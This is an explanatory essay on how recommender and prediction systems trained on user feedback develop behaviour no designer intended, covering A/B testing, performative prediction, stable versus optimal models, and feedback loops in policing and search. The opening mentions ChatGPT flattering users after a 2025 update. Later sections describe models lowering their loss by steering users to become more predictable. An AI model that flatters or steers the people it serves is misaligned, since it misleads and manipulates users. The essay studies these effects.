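# How optimisation on user feedback produces behaviour no designer specified

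## Systems that learn from the people they serve

Optimisation on user feedback means repeatedly adjusting an automated system so that people respond to it in ways its operator counts as success. Video apps optimise for minutes watched, advertising platforms for clicks and purchases, and chatbot companies for, among other things, thumbs-up ratings. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. Engineers choose a score and run a procedure that searches for settings that score well, rather than writing the rules for picking a video or phrasing an answer. The search can produce behaviour that nobody at the company asked for. A job advertisement may reach mostly men even though the advertiser chose an audience of both sexes. A chatbot may start to flatter its users, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

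### One cycle of a video ranker

When a viewer opens a hypothetical short-video app, a retrieval step narrows the library to about a hundred candidates, a program called the ranker puts them in order, and the app plays the top six. Real pipelines are broadly similar. *GoalRank* (2025), a paper about a platform with over half a billion daily users, describes a ranking stage that takes in 120 candidates and shows six.

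This ranker sorts videos by predicted watch time. The prediction comes from a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The function takes in facts about the viewer, the video and the time of day, and returns a number of seconds. Suppose it returns 48 seconds for a cake-decorating clip and 31 seconds for a guitar lesson. The app shows only the top six videos, which include the cake clip but not the guitar lesson, which ranks ninth. The viewer watches the cake clip for 70 seconds, and the app logs that time.

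That log entry is a user signal, which is a recorded response that the operator treats as evidence of success. Likes, skips, shares and survey answers are also user signals, and YouTube says its system learns from over 80 billion a day. Most come from people simply using the app. Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that YouTube's researchers chose in 2016 to train on completed viewings instead of thumbs ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewings.

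Watch time is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company optimises in place of what it or the viewer wants. YouTube gives its recommender two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction, neither of which appears in its logs. So the company has changed its proxies as it found fault with them. By YouTube's own account, it learned in 2011 that people were clicking on videos they turned out not to want. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it now counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so for most viewers this measure relies on another model's prediction of how they would have answered.

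The training objective is the quantity that the learning procedure tries to make as small (or as large) as possible. Here it is the average squared error over all n logged viewings:

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ is the information about viewing i, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's forecast with parameters θ, and yᵢ is the number of seconds the viewer watched. The cake clip adds (70 − 48)² = 484 to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average. This objective does not favour longer viewing. A model would score perfectly if it forecast two seconds for every video and viewers watched each one for two seconds. The preference for longer viewing comes from the sorting step, which plays the videos with the highest forecasts, and later from the company's choice of which version to keep.

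Commercial ranking systems usually combine several predictions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform that scores each video on predicted viewing time, likes, shares and other actions, weighted according to the platform's business goals.

Suppose the company retrains its model every night with the day's log added. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that shape its next version. The log now shows 70 seconds of viewing for the cake clip, so forecasts for similar clips go up. It has no data for the guitar lesson, which the same viewer might have watched for two minutes, so nothing corrects the low forecast for guitar lessons. Similarly, a lender that follows a model's advice gets repayment data only on the loans it approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point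 out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the app gives a few places to videos the ranker does not favour, to find out how people respond. Exploration reduces viewing somewhat at first, and its benefit comes late and is hard to see. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023), based on work on one of the largest short-video platforms, reports that regular tests of exploration often show a neutral or even negative effect on engagement (observable activity such as clicks, shares and time spent).

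The tests are A/B tests, randomised experiments on live users. To test a new ranker (version B), engineers give it to a random share of viewers, keep a comparable group on the current one (version A), and compare the groups' average watch time. Because viewers are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the ranker. The platform behind *GoalRank* split its traffic into eight groups of tens of millions of people and ran each test for at least 14 days. The gains are small. *NEXT* (2026), a video recommender built on a vision-language model, raised watch time by 0.53%. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrected the errors of an existing watch-time predictor at three points in the pipeline. The corrections raised average time spent per device by 0.649%, 0.235% and 0.199%, and all three then went live for all traffic.

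An A/B test can measure effects precisely and still not show which version is better. The metrics can disagree, as they did in *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025), where watch time and sharing fell slightly while likes and comments rose slightly, and someone then has to decide which metrics matter. A test can also be too short. Narayanan cites a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a two-week test would have picked the wrong version.

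Two processes have now shaped the hypothetical app. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce forecasting error, and staff choose between models by keeping whichever version wins its test. Suppose version B wins by 0.4%. It ships, and nobody needs to know why it won. Perhaps it gives slightly higher placement to clips that break off just before the finished cake appears, and viewers stay on to look for part two. After thirty such wins, the feed could be full of clips that stop short, even though the training objective was always forecasting accuracy and no engineer ever mentioned endings. Staff can also use test results to change the ranking formula. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* says that YouTube's ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results" (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016, quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The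 YouTube Algorithm*).

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a toy experiment in which selection brought out behaviour that ordinary training almost never did. Each learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess at any one step was zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners given ordinary training almost never made such guesses. When an outer procedure periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth, learners in large populations often did, even though the loss function was the same. A company that ships the winners of its A/B tests also runs an outer procedure, though a much slower and cruder one with far fewer candidates. The experiment is therefore evidence that the effect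 is possible, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward, often counting reward that arrives much later. The ranker above does not learn this way, since it forecasts each viewing separately. A reinforcement-learning version might be rewarded for the minutes a viewer spends in the app over the coming month, so a video that did poorly tonight but brought the viewer back tomorrow would earn credit. However, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) show in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the whole cycle of training and release also fits the framework of reinforcement learning if one treats the choice of which model to release as the action.

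### What counts as unspecified behaviour

The feed of clips that stop short is an example of unspecified behaviour. A pattern in what a system does deserves that name if it meets three conditions:

- The pattern is regular. It recurs in circumstances that an observer could describe, which rules out a single odd recommendation.
- Optimisation produced it, through training, through selection by staff or through both.
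- No designer wrote it down or intended it.

Web advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus may be an example of behaviour no designer specified. Narayanan thinks they almost certainly result from optimising click rates rather than from malice. So few people click on any advertisement that one counts as a success if even one viewer in a thousand clicks on it, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, and click data don't record how many others were disgusted. Some advertisers have since learned to exploit this deliberately, though they did not design the system.

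On live platforms, the second condition tends to be the hard one to establish. In spring 2022 the platform that Luo and colleagues studied had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small constant to these clips' scores for a random tenth of users, and the boost ended for each user once they had received a clip. In a comparison of 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that responses to the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity and related entertainment, and later updates of the recommender then served more of it. The boosted group's feeds give this some support. In the eight weeks after the campaign, their share of gaming videos was 3.89% higher than in the comparison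 group, and their share of videos about books was 2.41% lower.

But the update is inferred from the feeds, and celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign had promoted, gained only 0.58%, which fits the story rather badly. People may also watch different things at three in the morning, so extra late-night use could by itself change the mix. The pattern was plainly regular and ran against the campaign's stated purpose. Optimisation probably produced it, but this is unproven.

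Four test cases show what the definition covers. The first is a software bug. Suppose the hypothetical app's timer keeps running while a video is paused. The inflated watch times are regular and unintended, but they fall outside the definition because they come from a programmer's mistake, not from optimisation. If the ranker then learns to promote recipe videos because cooks pause them while they work, that promotion does count as unspecified behaviour, even though a bug triggered it.

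A side effect that was foreseen is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer warns before launch that ranking by watch time will displace very short videos, and the company goes ahead. The company expected the effect but did not aim for it, and would have been just as happy if short videos had stayed common. The effect therefore counts as unspecified, because foreseeing something is different from intending it. This classification may seem lenient, but it does not apply if the company chose watch time partly to get rid of short videos, because then it intended the result and used a learning procedure to achieve it.

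An explicitly coded rule fails the third condition. Around 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula known as EdgeRank. Narayanan explains that engineers set by hand how much a photo should count relative to text, so if photos crowded out text, that was the result of weights someone had specified. Facebook later moved to machine-learned predictions, and a ranker that uses them can come to favour photos for one user and events for another with no such weight anywhere in the code. A hand-weighted feed and a learned one might look identical, so an observer who sees only the feed often cannot tell whether anyone specified its behaviour. Mixtures are also common, as with Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which put hand-set weights on learned predictions.

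Cases in which an operator discovers an effect and leaves it in place are disputed. According to Narayanan, Facebook used user surveys in early 2021 to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world", and found that posts with greater reach were more likely to be classed as bad. Its first model for demoting the bad posts worked, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker model instead.

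On one view, the tilt that remained was still unspecified, because the definition concerns origins and nothing the company learned in 2021 could change how the tilt had come about. On another, a company that knows of an effect and turns down a working remedy to protect app opens has chosen that effect. The disagreement is partly about whether "intended" covers what people keep as well as what they set out to make, and partly about control. Narayanan holds that engineers have very little control over what their recommendation algorithms bring about, and an operator who can see a problem but not fix it has chosen much less than one who declines a fix. Facebook in 2021 looks closer to declining. It seems best to say that the tilt arose unspecified, and that what was left of it became company policy when Facebook, knowing of the effect, picked the weaker model.

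The question of responsibility changes once the operator discovers the behaviour. Before then, the question is whether the operator took reasonable care, including whether it tested for such effects and should have expected them. Afterwards, it is what the operator knew, what the remedy would have cost, and who was harmed in the meantime. Courts have begun to ask platforms these questions. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their services and awarded the plaintiff $3 million, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The jury concluded that the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive and that executives knew this and failed to protect their youngest users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Deliberate design would exclude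 the behaviour from the definition, but negligence alone would not. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

### Four sources

Unspecified behaviour can arise in four ways, and a single case may involve several of them.

A faulty proxy can increase while the thing it is meant to measure does not. Narayanan notes that when YouTube ranked by clicks, sexualised and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous.

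Data shaped by a system's earlier outputs can be misleading even when the measure is sound and nobody is gaming it. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app recommends the route it predicts will be fastest, drivers take it, and the resulting jam makes the prediction wrong.

Competition among parties such as advertisers, video makers and automated bidding programs can produce an outcome that none of them chose. Each party adjusts to the ranking and to the others, and those adjustments change the ranking's inputs.

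A system has an incentive to change its users whenever it would score higher if they were different. Krueger and colleagues observe that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict.

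## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do, and social scientists argued about this long before recommender systems existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, describes the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. He saw the same problem in all predictions about the social world, but not in predictions about nature. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, in which a false belief about a situation prompts new behaviour that makes the belief come true.

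In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be right even though people react to it. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ). At least one such forecast exists if R has no jumps. The graph of R then runs unbroken from the left side of a unit square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and each point added to the forecast lowers the result by 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60% then produces 58%, but a forecast of about 58.3% comes true.

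This argument does not show how to find the right forecast, and it fails if R jumps. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think the result almost never applies, because people's reactions are so rarely continuous. Jumps do occur in schools. Public schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, according to research cited by Farina and Perdomo (2026) in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*.

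### A model and the data it produces

The modern version of the problem concerns models that make a separate prediction for each person and are repeatedly retrained. The standard framework dates from 2020 and comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

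The central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people would generate if the operator deployed a model with parameters θ. For a video app, D(θ) would describe what viewers watched, and for how long, while a ranker with parameters θ chose the videos. Ordinary machine learning in effect assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The operator generally does not know the map and can learn about it only by deploying a model and observing the resulting data.

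A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a single data point z. Squared error is one example. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it would itself produce:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

E is the average over the data shown in the subscript. The parameters θ appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data used to score them.

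Retraining takes account of only one of these effects. Perdomo and colleagues call an idealised version of it, in which each new model is the best fit to unlimited data from the one before, repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

The term argmin_θ means "the θ that makes the following quantity smallest". The data come from the old model θₜ and stay fixed during the search for a new θ.

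There are now two senses in which a model can be the best. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is scored on the data it would itself produce:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

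An operator can check stability with data from the current model alone. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to certify, because the operator would have to know how every other model would do on data that nobody has collected. Finding an optimal model also takes stricter assumptions, and most research has aimed at stability instead, according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026).

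### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a visible feature X, either 1 or −1. The model forecasts a chance of heads of 1/2 + θX, and the true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The number μ is the effect of the feature itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the true chance in its own direction. Heads could mean that the viewer finishes a cookery clip, and X = 1 that the viewer likes cookery. A higher forecast gives the clip a better place in the feed, which makes viewers more likely to finish it.

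Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and suppose the first data come from a time when the forecast was 1/2 for everyone (θ = 0). When X = 1, heads came up 60% of the time, so ordinary learning picks θ = 0.1. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.63. Retraining then gives θ = 0.13, which raises the chance to 0.639, and the next round gives θ = 0.139. Each step is 0.3 times the one before, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The model is stable there because its forecast for X = 1, about 0.643, matches the true chance of heads when it is deployed.

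The stable model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a 64.3% chance happen 64.3% of the time. But it does not have the lowest loss. If an event has true chance p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when p is 1/2. The term (p − f)² is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Substituting the coin's formulas for p and f gives PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

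| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | True chance | Unpredictability | Penalty for error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model forecasts 0.75 when the true chance is only 0.675. This exaggeration adds 0.0056 to its loss, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.0102 compared with the stable model. The forecast with the lowest loss is therefore miscalibrated, and it achieves that loss by changing the outcomes. A model can reach a low loss by fitting the data as they are, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the data to where they are easier to fit, which they call steering.

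Retraining would undo the steering. On data collected under the optimal model (θ = 0.25), the best fit is θ = 0.175, with a loss of 0.2194 against 0.2250 for the model in use. Once deployed, however, the new model would have a loss of about 0.227, and further retraining would move θ back towards 0.143. An operator who ran A/B tests and kept the model with the lower prediction error would tend to move θ towards 0.25 instead, because an A/B test measures each model's error on the people exposed to it. Nightly retraining and A/B testing can therefore move a system in different directions, even when both use the same loss. In either case, steering can occur without anyone intending it, though whether a real system gains by changing its users depends on what it optimises and over what period.

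### When retraining settles

Retraining the coin model converges quickly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimisation always converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three numbers describe how people react and what shape the loss has:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much people react. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The theorem measures the difference between data sets by the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one has to shift the data points to turn one set into the other.
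- Strong convexity, γ, means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. A flat-bottomed bowl would not do, since a slight tilt could send its lowest point a long way.
- Joint smoothness, β, means that the slope of the bowl changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters.

The proof combines these limits. Two models a distance d apart produce data that differ by at most εd. The slopes of their loss functions then differ by at most βεd, and with curvature γ their lowest points are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and if that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3, the same factor by which the steps shrank.

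Without these assumptions, retraining can fail to settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This would happen if a school gave a pupil enough help to guarantee that she graduates when her forecast is below 1/2, and otherwise left her to fail. If the model forecasts 1, she fails, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. She then gets help and graduates, so retraining changes it back to 1, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses 1/2, and no finite ε can bound that reaction.

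Even without a jump, retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no curvature. In another of their examples, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. For any given y, the loss is a straight line in θ. If θ is positive, y is positive too, and retraining picks θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round picks θ = 1. Retraining keeps switching between −1 and 1 however small ε is, unless it starts at exactly 0. In ordinary learning, strong convexity mainly makes the search faster, but here convergence can depend on it.

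Many systems learn by small corrections instead of finding the best fit in each round. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, showed that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for gradient descent, the usual method of small corrections. Below the threshold, gradient descent converges with a suitable step size, and at or above it, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever the step sizes. The theorems do not directly cover a modern video ranker, since the loss of a deep neural network is not convex in its parameters. They also give no guarantee when people react strongly. In that case it matters what retraining ends up relying on, which is the subject of *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026).

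### Drift, gaming and Goodhart's law

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. People watch more football during a World Cup whichever ranker is running. Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift and usually respond by retraining on recent data. Performative change, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress, results from the deployment itself, so deploying the retrained model causes further change. A change is concept drift if the data would have changed in the same way under a different model, and performative if not. An A/B test can show which it is, but a log from one deployed model cannot, because a rise in football viewing looks the same in the log whether the tournament or the ranker caused it.

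Strategic gaming is one kind of performativity, in which people change what the model sees to get a better decision. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines, in proportion to the weight the bank's model gave each one. Such adaptation can be harmless or even welcome. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata (2025) contrasts opening extra credit cards, which raises a person's score without making them more creditworthy, with studying harder to get into a school, which makes an applicant a better candidate. Both reactions are performative, but only the first is gaming. Performativity can also occur without any strategy, as with the borrower who defaults because the bank charged a high interest rate.

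Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues accept that some, but not all, performative effects fit the law. For example, drivers who crowd onto the road that a navigation app recommends are not manipulating anything. Performativity does not require a faulty proxy either. The coin model predicts exactly what its operator wants to know, yet the coin still reacts to the prediction.

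### Whether a stable model is a good model

There is a reasonable case for stable models, because they end the cycle in which each new model makes itself out of date, and under some conditions they are close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change as a data point changes. If θ for the coin stays between 0 and 0.5, so that every forecast is a possible probability, L_z is 1 and the bound on the distance is 0.3, compared with an actual distance of 0.107.

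The stable forecast is sometimes also the one with the lowest loss. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a forecast of a slow journey keeps other drivers away and makes the journey faster. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute by which the forecast exceeds 30 shortens the trip by 0.2 minutes. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 40 minutes, and the trip then takes 40 minutes. This forecast has no error, so no other forecast can have a lower loss.

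But the limit on the distance between the stable point and the best model can be too loose to be informative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a problem in which retraining converges to the worst model available. The outcome is z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Suppose β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8, and θ ranges from −1 to 1. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model shrinks towards 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends. The convergence theorem holds, since 0.8 is below γ/β = 1, but the limit on the distance is 1.6, more than the distance from 0 to either end. Retraining can converge to the worst model once ε is above γ/(2β), half the threshold for convergence.

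Calibration does not guarantee that a stable model predicts well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is calibrated on average, and can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous statistical test of calibration. Yet these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their loss is about 0.25, the highest possible in this problem. A forecast of either 0% or 100% would reduce the loss to 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

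The examples so far show that a stable model can predict badly. In addition, neither stability nor optimality measures people's welfare. In the imaginary school, the optimal forecast is exactly 1/2. The pupil then gets no help and fails, for a loss of 0.25. With a forecast of 0.49, she would get help and graduate, but the loss would be 0.26. The loss measures only the gap between forecast and outcome, so it is lower for the forecast under which she fails. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns of a similar problem in healthcare, where even an accurate model can have unwanted effects.

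An operator could instead put the outcome into the loss. Perdomo mentions the loss −y, which is lower the more often the desired outcome y occurs. Every model then counts as stable, because the number of graduates in data the school has already collected is the same whichever model one scores. To learn which model would lead more pupils to graduate, the school has to compare deployments. Similarly, if a recommender has settled down, its predictions fit its current viewers, but those viewers may or may not be better off than they would have been with another recommender.

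### Populations with a memory

Under the distribution map, people respond to the current model as if it were the first they had met. However, *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out that loan applicants may need months to build up the credit history that a new model rewards. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model, written as d′ = Tr(d; θ), where d is the population's present state. In their version of stability, the population no longer changes under the model, and the model is the best fit to that population. They also cover groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, so that some people are still adapting to an old one.

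A feedback loop that would otherwise settle can diverge when outcomes also depend on past outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts one number, such as hours watched per week, and the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × forecast. Retraining sets each forecast equal to the last outcome, and the sequence converges to 2.5. Now suppose habit adds 0.6 × the previous outcome, as in an example of Brown and colleagues. Starting from 1, the forecasts run 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit. Raising the forecast by one hour adds only 0.6 hours of viewing at first, but if the operator kept the higher forecast, habit would build the effect up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 hours. With the same coefficient on both terms, retraining settles only if that coefficient is below 0.5, while without memory it would settle for any coefficient below 1. Brown and colleagues prove convergence to a stable pair when reactions to both the model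 and the past are weak enough.

Farina and Perdomo showed in November 2026 that one can drop all assumptions about how people respond, at the price of a weaker kind of stability. Their result concerns online learners, which update after each new piece of data. The regret of such a learner after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min_θ Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

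Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round, Regret(T)/T, shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a learner has sublinear regret and the loss is bounded, a random mixture of all the models it has produced is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the data. The proof is short because guarantees of low regret already hold against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model can cause no more regret than that opponent. For gradient descent on convex losses, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller.

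In the school example, suppose the school fits its model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. If its first forecast is 1, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, approaching 1/2. No single forecast is stable, but the pupil graduates half the time over the whole run, and no fixed forecast would have fitted those outcomes much better than the mixture. Without randomness, a stable model may not exist, and finding one can be computationally intractable once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even when the loss is well behaved and reactions are continuous. The mixture is also optimal in this example, but Farina and Perdomo leave open what conditions would make that true more generally.

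The same proof applies when people respond to the entire history of models. It then guarantees a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. Farina and Perdomo take their results to explain why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. That is right if a runaway loop is one in which the learner always has reason to replace its model, but retraining can still push people's behaviour to an extreme. Suppose that in the viewing example nobody can watch more than 40 hours a week. Retraining pushes viewing up to 40 hours and keeps it there. The forecast is then also 40, so it has no error and the sequence is stable by this definition.

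## Repeated retraining when a system strongly influences its data

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough to the model. This guarantee may well not apply to large platforms, because the order in which they show things strongly affects what people choose. If most of what a system records is a reaction to its own earlier choices, retraining might amplify those choices without limit, or it might still recover what people would have chosen without the system's influence.

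### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this influence. An investigator picks a population (of people or of searches, say), a set A of changes the platform could make, and an outcome z. Performative power is the largest average change in the outcome that any of those changes would cause:

PP = max_{a∈A} (1/n) Σ E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|

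Here n is the size of the population, z₀(q) is the outcome for member q under the current system, and z_a(q) is the outcome under change a. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, for a navigation app, performative power would measure how far the company could shift traffic by changing its published forecasts. *Performative Power* also applies the definition to an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than in the second. The number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the difference is tiny as a share of showings but is a 21% increase over the second slot's usual rate.

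*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of search engines without the companies' help. The researchers wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged result pages on the user's own computer. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people recruited in person or by email searched as usual with it installed. At each Google search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and picked one of seven arrangements at random. One was the original page, and the others swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. The researchers dropped each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and some clicks on pages the extension could not reliably rearrange. This left 45,625 clicks,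 almost 99% of them on Google.

Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. On searches that normally bring up a shopping box, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it appeared one place lower on a page with the box and advertisements than when it appeared in its usual place on a page without them.

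The participants were not a representative sample, but the European Commission's 2017 decision against Google reported a similar effect in Britain when a result dropped two places. The findings are also lower bounds on Google's power, since the extension made only small changes. Larger changes might have made the search results bad enough to alter people's search habits, a problem that ended a Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation after one week.

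In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. A ranker retrained on raw clicks would therefore tend to keep its existing order, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. So the clicks reflected relevance as well as position, though position had the more obvious effect.

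Researchers have rarely measured how a model's predictions change the data it later receives. Standard monitoring tools raise an alarm when data change, whatever the cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues wrote that they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a change caused by a model's predictions. Their test replaces some predictions with an arbitrary pattern, reverses the pattern at intervals and checks whether the incoming data follow it. The test worked on artificial data and on real datasets to which they had added changes caused by predictions.

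### The case for runaway loops

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model software that tells a police department where to patrol. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there.

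If the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of patrols in area A eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the officer instead finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, all the patrols go to B in the long run, because a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball, each added ball leads to more visits, and nothing counteracts the shift.

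The imbalance can grow very slowly, however. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would hold about 300,000 balls before black outnumbered red by two to one. The effect was much faster in a simulation that Ensign and colleagues based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. In that simulation, the crime rates differed more and old records gradually disappeared. Within 1,000 simulated days, the department was sending every patrol to one area, although the crime rates justified sending only 56.7% there.

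The amount of crime is fixed in this model, and patrols change only which crimes are recorded. Fybish and Susnjak class this mechanism separately from loops in which a decision changes the outcome itself. The runaway result also depends on the assumption that the department learns about an area only by sending an officer there. Residents' calls, however, come in from both areas wherever the officer is. If calls and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives area A 46.4% of patrols in the 10%-versus-11% example, close to the correct 47.6%. If calls have only a tenth of the weight, A gets 37.6%, which is too low but far from zero.

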